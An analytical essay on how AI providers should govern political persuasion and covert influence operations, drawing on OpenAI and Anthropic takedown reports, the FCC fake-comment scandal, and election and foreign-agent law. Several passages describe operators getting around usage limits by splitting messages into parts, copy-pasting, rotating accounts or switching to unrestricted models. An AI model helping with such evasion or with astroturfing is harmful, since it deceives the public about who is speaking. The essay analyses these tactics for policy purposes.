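The Kenyan user who ordered batches of 50 tweets would have a ratio of 50 voices to one consenting person if each tweet went to a different fake account. But Anthropic describes a network of fake accounts and local influencers, and says that Kenyan agencies commonly pay such influencers. If 25 influencers agreed to post and the operator ran the other 25 accounts, 26 consenting people would be behind the 50 voices. The ratio would fall to about 1.9, but readers would be no better informed. The instruction to make the tweets look like spontaneous comment is therefore better evidence than any estimate of the ratio.

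The same user turned a promotional message for retail brands into a series of apparently ordinary tweets, with a link in every fifth one. A ban on political campaigning wouldn't cover that work, even though the tweets deceive people in the same way. The shared template also suggests that the user was writing for clients. Reusing a template isn't suspicious on its own, because any copywriter does it.

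A marketing company in the Philippines appears to have run both a set of TikTok channels and the accounts that praised their videos. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a public relations firm in Makati, used the model to analyse posts about politics, choose themes for replies and write comments in bulk. The operation ran five TikTok channels that posted the same videos with different captions in support of President Bongbong Marcos. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then praised the videos or criticised the vice-president, Sara Duterte. If one team controlled all of these accounts, the ratio of accounts to people would depend on the team's size but would almost certainly be well above 1. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive* appeared.

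The comments were usually no longer than ten words. A thousand comments of that length total at most 10,000 words, which is less than many honest users generate when working on a long document. A provider that measured only the amount of text might therefore not notice the operation. It posted thousands of comments, and none that OpenAI found received more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, and the pitches revealed more about the plan than the comments did.

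The ratio doesn't capture how often each voice speaks, which was very often in the Rwandan network. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes this network on X, which supported President Paul Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. Polity (2024) reports at least 464 accounts and more than 650,000 messages since January 2024. That is about 1,400 messages per account. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) says that, following the Clemson University researchers' lead, the company banned ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda that were producing batches of partisan comments before the country's elections.

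Some of the X accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour, and many accounts sometimes posted the same tweet. OpenAI thought one aim might have been to make hashtags trend. The hashtags sometimes reached the top ten in Rwanda, though other people used them too. A trending list counts posts, so even a real supporter with a ratio of 1 can make a slogan look more popular than it is by posting 300 times an hour.

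OpenAI called the Rwandan tweets "theme and variations". There are only so many ways to make one point in a short text, so the more versions a model writes, the more likely they are to resemble each other. This resemblance helps investigators find a common author. It doesn't show whether the people named as senders agreed, since a union's 5,000 letters would also resemble each other.

In the American case, the operators probably never needed a batch. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 accounts on X that supported Donald Trump and other Republican candidates by using AI to reply to other people's posts. In two primaries, the accounts also attacked one Republican on behalf of another. They posted more than 130,000 times, or about 190 times each over some eight months, a pace that many real enthusiasts exceed. Many of the posts were about sport, probably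 to make the accounts look like ordinary people.

The accounts mostly gave opinions and rarely shared outright falsehoods, so a rule against false claims would have missed most of what they did. Linvill and Warren think the goal was to make support for a candidate or an issue look wider than it was. They thought it very unlikely that a lone enthusiast ran the network, and possible, if not likely, that a domestic campaign did. Even with a team of ten behind it, the network would have a ratio of about 69. Each post was one reply to one stranger, which looks harmless on its own. To detect the network, a provider would have had to notice that the replies were automated, or notice the instructions behind them.

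### Fake comments on net neutrality

Millions of fake public comments can be produced without a foreign government or a language model. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that about 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

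Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet companies and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. The coalition hired six "lead generators", marketing firms that were supposed to find willing members of the public by offering prizes such as gift cards. Nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). Law & Crime reports that the comments used the names and personal details of real people without their knowledge or consent.

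The campaign began with the ordinary practice of helping people write to a regulator, and a trade group may pay a firm to find people who share its view and do this. Gift cards make the support look less heartfelt, but it is still real if people read the comment and agree with it. The lead generators plainly crossed the line when they made up people's agreement.

Broadband for America's conduct is harder to judge. It wanted to show "widespread grassroots support" for repeal while hiding the industry's role, which was deceptive about the sponsor even if every comment had been genuine. But the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law (Fortune, 2021). Three of the lead generators agreed to pay a combined $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding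 18 Million Fake Comments*.

A usage policy that penalised only knowing deception would reward sponsors for not asking questions. A provider could instead require anyone who submits comments on behalf of many people to keep a record of each person's consent and to check a random sample. The sample needn't be large. If a tenth of the names were false, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30). A dishonest contractor could fabricate the consent records as well, so someone else should contact the people in the sample.

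The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments, in support of net neutrality. If the student alone was behind them, the speaker ratio was 7.7 million, by far the highest of any case here, and the student needed no company, no client and almost no money. A rule that applied only to professional operators would have missed nearly half of the fake comments.

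### Whether volume should ever be enough

OpenAI forbids campaign content "at scale" but doesn't say how much that is. On its help page, it tells campaigns to look at their workflow, which suggests that it cares more about how content is produced than how much there is. This guidance doesn't help a volunteer who wants four posts for a local candidate's page and finds "posts" among the examples of prohibited content.

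One argument for leaving the number out is that operators can't stay just below a limit they don't know. But honest users don't know the limit either, and two reviewers may treat the same request differently. Douek's complaint about Facebook applies here almost unchanged, because the company decides how many is too many and outsiders can't tell whether it does so consistently.

A published limit would solve that problem, but operators could get around it. If a provider allowed 20 campaign messages per account per day, the fake-news operator in Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, could still have produced 580 a day. Operators could also ask for parts instead of whole messages. With ten openings, ten middles and ten endings, simple software can assemble 1,000 different letters from 30 short pieces of text. Or they could switch to a model with fewer restrictions, as the network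 that Clemson researchers studied did in June 2024 when it moved from OpenAI's technology to Dolphin. The limit would also restrict the honest challenger with three volunteers, who would reach it on a busy day.

Requiring a person to approve each message is less strict than it sounds. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 5,000 letters can approve them all in about seven hours. Influence operations may also have plenty of human supervision. The Iranian exile network that impersonated an activist had a committee to approve material and correctors who passed work up to managers. OpenAI is right not to let human review excuse segmented campaign messages, because review by the sender proves little. Approval by the person whose name is on the message is much more meaningful, because it brings the speaker ratio down to 1, but a provider usually can't see who gave the approval.

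A ban on automated distribution is useful because a provider can sometimes see the violation. OpenAI forbids users to connect campaign messages to outside distribution tools. Such a rule could have caught the Clemson network's automatic replies, or the Bangladeshi operator's script for uploading videos to YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead. Users can get around the ban by copying and pasting. In several sessions, the Kenyan user's 50 tweets came with a button for copying them all, so people could post them by hand. The ban also stops a campaign from scheduling its weekly newsletter, even though the newsletter deceives nobody.

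None of the three limits distinguishes the union from the operator with fifty fake accounts. They make deception slower and more expensive, which a provider may reasonably want. But volume works better as a reason to ask questions than as a violation. When a user requests political messages in the voices of, say, more than ten people, the model or a reviewer could ask who those people are and whether they have agreed. The operator would have to lie to answer questions that the union can easily answer truthfully. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but an honest user who crosses it would only have to answer a question, not lose an account.

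The rule behind the question could be *do not make it appear that more people hold a view, or reached it independently, than is true.* The word "independently" is needed to cover cases like the 14 Facebook pages, where real accounts pose as separate sources. The rule shouldn't apply to party members who repeat a slogan, because most people assume that party members coordinate.

Volume alone should be enough to cross the line when it drowns out other people or distorts a count. The High Five operators wrote that they wanted to inundate the comment sections of Facebook posts. A citizen who sends a regulator 10,000 comments under their own name has a speaker ratio of 1 and hides nothing, but officials would still have to search through those comments to find everyone else's. An ordinary rule against spam already covers this, whether the comments concern net neutrality or a commercial product.

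## Whether campaigns, advocacy groups and foreign states need different rules

A rule against spam applies equally to a citizen and a foreign ministry. People disagree more about whether rules on political persuasion should also treat everyone the same, because voters can punish a party that lies to them but not a foreign government.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written one set of political rules for everyone. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, and that a single section now covers this conduct, whether political or commercial. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out another new passage, under which the policy doesn't categorically exclude any industry, so a lobbying firm may use Claude on the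 same terms as any other business.

A single rule for all customers suits a company that often doesn't know who they are. If a local party were allowed to do something that a foreign ministry wasn't, the ministry could simply hire a local agency to open the account. The harm to readers is also the same, since a fake power-station engineer misleads them just as much whether a local electricity company or a foreign government created the persona.

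American and European legislators favour stricter rules for foreigners, at least during elections. They reason that an election is how a community governs itself, and outsiders don't have to live with the result. Foreign governments also have large budgets and intelligence services, and voters in the target country can't remove them from office.

Another position is to give domestic campaigns wider permission if they identify themselves. Meta requires political advertisers to prove who they are and to name whoever paid for each ad. Similarly, Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply to verification programmes that adjust Claude's safeguards for them. A political version would let verified campaigns do things the provider refuses to others, such as running a chatbot for voters. This would matter more at OpenAI, since Anthropic already allows most honest campaigning.

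### What the law forbids, and whom it binds

US law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections. The statute, *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, covers donations, independent spending for or against a candidate, and "electioneering communications", which are broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before a vote. The ban applies to foreign governments and companies as well as individuals, but not to US permanent residents. The Federal Election Commission also prohibits foreign nationals from taking part in anyone else's decisions about election spending.

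The leading case is *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011). Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to print flyers supporting Barack Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. A three-judge court upheld the ban that prevented him from doing so, in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. According to the FEC's summary, the court relied on earlier rulings that allowed governments to exclude foreign citizens from voting, jury service, police work and teaching in public schools.

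Bluman's flyers were about as dangerous as the leaflets Margaret McIntyre handed out in Ohio. The court ruled against Bluman because he didn't belong to the political community holding the election. This reasoning has a weak point, because a juror or police officer exercises public power, while someone with a flyer only tries to persuade the people who have it. *Contextualizing Corruption*, a law review article that supports restricting foreign election spending, says the decision "sits on shaky foundations". The Supreme Court affirmed it without hearing full argument.

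The *Bluman* ruling also left foreigners a lot of room, because Kavanaugh wrote that the statute doesn't forbid "issue advocacy", meaning speech that doesn't expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A foreign government could pay for online posts saying that a senator voted to raise electricity bills, as long as the posts don't tell people how to vote. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* criticises this gap. The Institute for Free Speech's *Part II* instead emphasises that the court was dealing with basic liberties and did not decide how far foreigners may speak about American politics in general.

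The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires foreign agents to disclose whom they work for but lets them argue for almost anything. People who do political or publicity work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign government, party or company generally have to register with the Justice Department, report what they are paid and label their material with the client's name. Accredited diplomats don't need to register. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which left unregistered publicists facing mainly civil penalties.

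Americans also have a right to receive foreign propaganda. Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held back unsealed "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because people might be afraid to tell officials that they wanted communist literature. The right belonged to Lamont as a reader, so it didn't matter whether the Chinese government had any right to speak. But Lamont knew where the magazine came from, so the case offers little support to a network that hides its origin.

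The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, requires political ads to name their sponsors. In the three months before an election or referendum, companies that sell political advertising services may serve only EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in it, and EU organisations that no outsider ultimately owns or controls. At other times, foreign sponsors can advertise if they follow the disclosure rules and national law allows it. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply, which also shut out the domestic campaigns that the regulation permits.

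The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election result or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. High-risk systems will need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

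Most of the AI Act's duties for a campaign chatbot would fall on whoever turns a general-purpose model into the chatbot. The original model's developer would normally have to help by providing information and documentation, but it can avoid that duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots therefore gives the company a legal advantage in Europe.

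| Law | Whom it mainly binds | What it means for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on foreign election spending | The foreign sponsor, and Americans who accept the money | Possible liability for *knowingly* giving substantial assistance |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | The foreign sponsor's agent in the United States | No general duty to check whether customers have registered |
| *Lamont* and the First Amendment | American governments | The provider may still refuse to write foreign propaganda |
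| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsors, publishers and sellers of political advertising services | Probably little for a general chatbot, but more for a paid service that prepares political ads |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Whoever supplies or uses a system meant to influence votes | Direct duties if the provider itself offers such a system |

A provider's risk of unlawfully assisting foreign election spending depends on what it knows. The FEC describes substantial assistance as active involvement intended to help a prohibited transaction succeed. Selling an ordinary subscription to a stranger falls well short of that, but continuing to serve a customer after learning that a foreign government is paying for "vote for" messages would be much harder to defend.

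Sanctions can bind a provider more directly than any of the laws in the table. In September 2024, the United States sanctioned the parent organisations of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. American companies generally may not provide services to them, even to help with an accurate and openly signed article.

### Campaigns that voters can punish

A candidate who signs a message can lose votes over it, for example if it contains an invented figure for electricity prices. Opponents check the candidate's leaflets, journalists ask about them, and in many countries an election authority examines the campaign's accounts. This is a good reason to give signed domestic campaigning more freedom, but it doesn't apply to a campaign that hides who is behind it. The marketing firm behind the "High Five" comments praising President Marcos operated in the Philippines, but Filipino voters could hardly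 hold anyone responsible for comments that seemed to come from ordinary people.

Domestic campaigns can also do more damage than foreign ones, because they usually have a larger audience and know it better. A governing party may have branches in every town, millions of phone numbers and friendly television stations, while a covert foreign network often starts with a few hundred fake accounts with no followers. The broadband industry's campaign on net neutrality was American, so a provider that watched mainly for foreign operations might have missed it.

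A provider could grant specific permissions to groups that identify themselves. Suppose a candidate wants a chatbot that answers questions about an energy plan. The candidate's staff would give the provider the candidate's registration number. Because anyone can copy that number, the provider would confirm the request through the contact details on the public election register. The staff would then agree to label the chatbot with the candidate's name and to supply the documents it answers from. The ban on deception would still apply in full.

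But official registration is a poor test where the government controls the register. Before Rwanda's election in July 2024, the electoral commission disqualified Diane Rwigara, a critic of President Paul Kagame. Kagame won with about 99% of the vote. A provider that gave extra permissions only to registered candidates would have given them to Kagame and not to Rwigara. Providers should therefore accept other evidence of identity, such as a public website and a named person who takes responsibility, although this makes checking slower and less certain.

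Even in a democracy, an identity check has drawbacks. A party with a legal department can complete it in an afternoon, while three volunteers may give up. A provider may also decide that checking campaigns isn't worth the money and refuse them all, as Google's and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising in the EU suggests. It is therefore better to require identification for a few riskier uses than for drafting an email.

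### Advocacy groups and exiles

OpenAI's lobbying ban is hardest on groups that can't afford professional help. Suppose a tenants' association with two volunteers wants the city council to cap heating charges, and the company that owns the buildings opposes the cap. Read literally, OpenAI's policy bars both sides from using its models to write to the council. The company can have its law firm write the letter, while the volunteers have to write theirs themselves.

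If OpenAI wants to stop only professional lobbying, it could start from US lobbying law. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, someone is generally a lobbyist for a client if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Since January 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyists has generally had to register only if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The tenants' association would spend far less than that.

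The Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition would leave out appeals that ask the public to contact officials, which is what a platform like FiscalNote's VoterVoice is for. A large trade association could also divide its work among many small groups to stay below a spending limit. Anthropic avoids these problems by allowing lobbying at any scale and forbidding users to hide the sponsor. Trade associations and tenants then follow the same rule, and officials can see which of them is behind an appeal.

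A rule about sponsors still has to specify how much a group must reveal. A human rights organisation may receive grants from a dozen foundations, some of them foreign. Naming every donor on every post would be impractical and sometimes dangerous. A workable reading of Anthropic's clause would require the group to name itself and anyone who commissioned or paid for that particular message, but not general donors who have no say in it.

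Foreign funding alone is a bad reason to treat a group as a foreign state's mouthpiece. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, registration depends on whether someone acts at a foreign client's direction or request. A 2024 Georgian law instead required groups to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" if more than 20% of their income came from abroad. An independent election monitor could easily exceed 20% without taking instructions from anyone, so a provider that copied the Georgian test would help governments discredit their critics.

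Registration creates a different problem for dissidents. Even if the provider never publishes their names, it would hold a list that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. The case for anonymity is especially strong for dissidents, and a provider can protect them by accepting an honest group description, such as "opponents of the government living abroad," which shows readers where a message comes from without naming anyone.

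Allowing pseudonyms but forbidding invented witnesses gives dissidents most of the safety they need. In a country that jails its critics, a false name may be the only safe way to speak. Inventing a witness or, as the MEK network did, impersonating someone's friend goes beyond hiding the speaker's name. Some people would go further and let opponents of a repressive state use fake identities, since the government controls much of the media anyway. The provider would then have to decide which opposition movements deserve the exception.

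### An ambassador's article and a covert network

Suppose an ambassador writes a newspaper article urging the host country to import electricity from the ambassador's home country. The ambassador's name and title appear above the text, so readers know whose interests it serves. A covert network could publish the same article under the name of an invented energy economist, and readers would think an independent expert had compared the suppliers.

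Anthropic's rules against deception allow the ambassador's article, unless it contains false claims, and forbid the economist's. OpenAI may refuse both as lobbying. Refusing the ambassador's would give readers very little protection from deception, and it might deprive them of an argument they would have wanted to hear, which was the Supreme Court's concern in *Lamont*.

An open foreign endorsement is a harder case. If a foreign ambassador writes "vote for the Energy Party", readers know who is speaking, but many people would object to a foreign state taking sides in their election. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars diplomats from interfering in the host country's internal affairs. A provider that shares this objection could refuse messages from foreign states for or against candidates, parties and ballot measures, but allow signed articles on policy.

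A narrow election rule of this kind rests on a value judgment, since the messages it covers deceive nobody. It would probably stop very little, because governments that want to sway a foreign election usually hide their involvement. Its main advantage is that it follows a distinction many people already accept. It would also be clearer than OpenAI's current wording, which bans "foreign or domestic election interference" but leaves unclear whether an open endorsement counts.

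A rule for foreign states should define "foreign" relative to the audience. A US State Department message to Kenyan voters is foreign to them. If an American provider defined the term relative to its own headquarters, it would treat American messages abroad as domestic and be suspicious of messages from every other country.

### Firms that work across borders

The distinction between domestic and foreign often fails because the firm, the client and the audience are in different countries. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes, for example, how DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana, used ChatGPT to support Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia in Ghana's 2024 presidential election. Its website, "Empowering Ghana", was presented as that of a youth initiative but listed a street address in Australia and an apparently invalid phone number.

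The Ghanaian operation also faked its popularity. The operators would ask ChatGPT for 30 short comments praising a Bawumia policy, then post them all from a single account. The Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation. On X, where the numbers looked more natural, "Empowering Ghana" had 1,535 followers. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the election, which Bawumia lost.

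OpenAI doesn't say who hired DigitSol. This was a domestic campaign using a contractor if Bawumia's party paid the Ghanaian office, or foreign interference if a client in the UAE paid. The website, the comments and the harm to Ghanaian voters would be the same either way. A provider with separate rules for campaigns and foreign states would have needed the client's name to know which rule applied, while the fake youth group was enough to show a violation.

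Anthropic linked a platform aimed at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to its network of fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The operators also pursued a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success. This doesn't prove that the prime minister or the regulator wanted the service, but the company clearly hoped for Malaysian government business. A rule against foreign sponsors wouldn't cover the operation if a Malaysian client was paying for it, because the Turkish company would only be a supplier.

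In the Central African Republic, Russia and the local government were on the same side. Anthropic linked the Russian-speaking operator behind Radio Lengo Songo's content to Politology, an influence group from the Wagner network. Russian foreign intelligence is thought to have taken over Politology in late 2023. The operator had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Staff scores helped decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names.

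The same operator prepared statements for the spokesperson of the Central African presidency. If the spokesperson adopted a statement and delivered it openly, it would be ordinary ghostwriting by a foreign writer. A strict rule on foreign states would still forbid this, and some people would welcome that. A rule against deception would instead apply to the radio scripts, which passed off Russian messages as the work of local journalists, and to the government documents the operator forged.

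A ban on foreign election messages wouldn't have applied to the operation that Anthropic traced to UAE officials, because its targets were officials and diplomats. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and published human rights reports through a front charity that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. They also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

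| Operation | Foreign element | Local element | Would a ban on foreign states' election messages settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | The firm had a UAE office | It also had a Ghanaian office and backed a Ghanaian candidate | Only if a foreign state was the client |
| Malaysia | A Turkish company sold the platform | Some of the work supported the prime minister | No, unless a foreign state was paying |
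| Central African Republic | A Russian-run operation | A local station, with content favourable to the government | Only for content about an election |
| UAE | Officials directed the work | It presented two speakers as independent Sudanese witnesses | No |

All four operations used false identities, so a ban on deception covers each of them without anyone having to determine which were foreign. A foreign link is still worth investigating, because it can help the target country understand the operation and may help the provider find related accounts, but the provider shouldn't have to establish one before acting.

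### Countries without access

Providers already treat some countries differently by not serving them. RTÉ lists China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the places where companies can't use Anthropic's commercial services. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. A user in Moscow or Tehran therefore breaks the rules by using Claude for any purpose, whatever they think of the government.

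Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's restrictions to businesses controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. These include any business that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can force such businesses to share data or help intelligence services, and worries that the businesses could use Claude to develop competing AI models. These are general reasons to distrust a customer, and none of them concerns political persuasion.

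An ownership test misses the simplest way for a state to buy influence, which is to become a client. A Chinese ministry can hire an independent agency in Nairobi without owning any part of it. The regional bar also didn't keep out three Iranian state-aligned accounts that Anthropic found, because their users had registered with foreign phone numbers. One user, from an organisation under Iran's culture ministry, wrote that the role of its cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that they would have foreign voices tell the story for them.

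Regional bans also block the wrong people. An Iranian student who wants to write against the government is barred from Claude just as the propaganda office is, and probably has less help getting a foreign phone number. But Anthropic offers its services in the UAE, where officials directed one of the most elaborate operations in its report. Access rules partly reflect a judgement about which countries are dangerous customers, and they can't replace rules against deceiving the public.

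A provider should record location violations separately from influence operations. If it closes 100 accounts for being in Russia and finds that five of them ran fake news sites, it should record five accounts as involved in influence operations. Counting all 100 would exaggerate how much deception comes from countries it already excludes.

### The provider's own government

Influence campaigns by the US military are a good test of whether a provider applies its rules consistently. In 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a network of accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Researchers at Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the network used invented personas and sham news outlets, and that most of its posts drew only a handful of likes or shares. Meta later said that people associated with the US military were behind the network it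 had removed.

In June 2024, Reuters revealed a more harmful campaign, in which the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage China's Sinovac vaccine, the first Covid vaccine available in the Philippines. The campaign began in 2020 and spread to other regions before ending in mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions. A senior defence official confirmed to Reuters that the military had run the campaign.

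The Philippine campaign was an easy case under the tests for deception. Readers were wrong about who was speaking, who was paying and how many Filipinos shared the view. If a Chinese agency had asked OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for the same posts about an American vaccine, the company would have had good reason to close the account and publish the case.

The published rules don't make clear whether a US agency could now get such help. Under its policy, Anthropic may agree to contracts that tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the limits and safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't name any bans that these contracts must keep, and it isn't limited to the US government or to democracies.

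In an earlier, more specific statement on government exceptions, Anthropic gave the example of allowing selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence, and said that other restrictions, including the one on disinformation campaigns, would remain. Readers disagreed about whether this promise, which the new clause doesn't repeat, covered every contract or only the example.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since named limits on military use, but covert influence abroad wasn't among them. In its 2026 dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic publicly refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that February, it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's 2025 usage policy also barred national security and intelligence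 uses "without our review and approval", so it could approve them. The companies' contracts may forbid covert propaganda, but a customer in Manila can't tell from these public statements whether they do.

There is a serious case for an exception. Elected officials oversee the US military, Congress has authorised some secret information operations, and rival states won't stop their own operations because an American company refuses to help the US with its. Armies have also long deceived each other, and few people would object to a fake radio message that sends an enemy unit to the wrong bridge.

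That argument works for deceiving an enemy commander, but much less well for deceiving civilians about a vaccine or an election. American oversight gives Filipinos no say in what the US military tells them, just as Russian law gives Moldovans no say over Russian state media. The principle behind *Bluman*, that outsiders shouldn't interfere in a community's self-government, applies outside the United States too. If a provider helped its own government run fake accounts, people abroad would also have good reason to doubt its reports on fake accounts run by anyone else.

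A provider could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing a short list of bans that no government contract can lift. If the list included fake identities aimed at civilian audiences, agencies could still use the model to translate, analyse foreign propaganda and write messages under their own names. A provider that allows more than this should say so, even if it can't describe particular operations.

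An AI company would also have to keep checking any exceptions it grants. In 2017, US Central Command asked Twitter to give special treatment to dozens of Arabic-language accounts, and Twitter shielded them from its spam and abuse filters. According to a December 2022 investigation in The Intercept, the accounts were open about their military connection at first, but many later hid it, and some stayed online for years.

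## Attributing an operation and deciding when a name is needed

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who runs or directs an operation. Providers often have to act before they can make that judgement. An agency that asks for posts from fifty invented citizens is planning a deception whether it is working for an energy ministry, a power company or no client.

An investigation can produce four findings. Each row of this table usually takes more evidence than the row above it.

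| Finding | Evidence that could support it | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| This account broke the rules | A request for posts from invented citizens | Closing the account |
| These accounts share an operator | The same custom software, payment card or internal documents | Closing the accounts together and reporting them as one operation |
| The operator is in a particular country | Several clues to location that don't share an innocent explanation | Stating the country, with a level of confidence |
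| A particular organisation or state directs the work | Contracts or instructions, confirmed by evidence from outside the account | Naming the organisation or state |

Investigators don't always reach the findings in this order. A user might upload a contract that names the client before anyone has noticed the user's other accounts.

### What a ban, a report and an accusation require

A provider can close an account for a violation without identifying the sponsor. Waiting for a name would let the operator continue, and the provider can reverse a mistaken ban.

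Closing several accounts together takes more evidence, because two honest customers may share an office connection or a VPN server. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensible safeguard that analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used when looking for websites that helped the Russian state outlet RT evade an EU ban. They attributed a site to RT only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as a shared internet address and a shared Google Analytics code.

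A public report also needs evidence that the accounts belong together, or it may present unrelated customers as a conspiracy. It doesn't need to name a sponsor. Social media platforms could still look for the posts if a provider wrote, "One operator used these accounts to produce fake news, and we don't know who paid." Jessica Brandt, who once ran the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish such reports regularly. She argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that they give journalists and researchers leads and help other companies act.

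Whether a public report should name the country suspected of running an operation depends on the evidence. People in the target country have good reason to want to know, but "likely from Russia" easily becomes "Russian" when others repeat it. If the evidence is weak, a provider can share its suspicion privately with other companies and leave the country out of the public report.

Naming an organisation requires the strongest evidence, because a mistake hurts people who may have no account and no way to appeal. A wrongly accused company can lose its clients, and in some countries a wrongly accused activist can go to prison. On the British government's probability scale, "highly likely" means 80–90%. If a provider named 20 organisations at that level of certainty, it should expect to be wrong about two to four of them.

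Naming a person or organization is worth this risk when it would change what somebody does. Voters may want to know that a candidate hired the agency, and readers may still be relying on a fake institute's website. There is seldom a good reason to name a junior employee or a lone user.

A provider should ask an organisation for its explanation before naming it publicly. Asking could warn the operator, but the provider can save its evidence and close the accounts first.

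### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

The most widely used framework, Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), comes from two research centres, one of them accredited by NATO. It divides the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as internet addresses and the ownership of websites. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including when and how they post. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who might benefit. Investigators should also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether assigning blame is proportionate and what might follow from it.

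An AI provider has some technical evidence, such as connection records, sign-up details and payments for the account. It usually can't see the client's payment to the operator, which would be especially valuable evidence. Smith and colleagues consider financial evidence among the clearest signs of control, but also the hardest to obtain.

Providers have more behavioural evidence, because they see the prompts and when users send them. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), for example, notes that the users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. This is a useful clue, but the hours don't single out mainland China, because Singapore, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone.

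Contextual evidence is the easiest to misread. A provider can see drafts and instructions that reveal the user's goal, but many people may share that goal. Pamment and Smith also warn that operators can design a campaign to look like someone else's work.

The framework dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and doesn't discuss the most revealing material an AI provider may hold, the operators' own working documents. Anthropic used such material to link three accounts to named Iranian propaganda institutions. The users had mentioned their employers and roles in conversation, and their documents carried the institutions' branding. Anthropic also found public sources that corroborated some of the users' identities. Because a user can lie about an employer and anyone can copy a logo, the accusation needs this outside confirmation to be convincing.

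Outsiders can seldom repeat an investigation like this. Of the 59 reports on influence operations that Pamment and Smith reviewed, only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited another source's, ten added evidence to one, and four made none. Newspapers that repeat OpenAI's attribution therefore don't independently confirm it.

### What "likely" means

Investigators use several confidence scales, and the same word can mean different things on each. Smith and colleagues compare the scales by converting each to a score out of 100. A score of 70 is "medium" in STIX, a common format for sharing information about threats, but "high confidence" on Microsoft's scale. (Microsoft uses a modified version of Pamment and Smith's framework, according to its *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023).) Smith and colleagues think defining each level matters more than which scale an investigator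 chooses.

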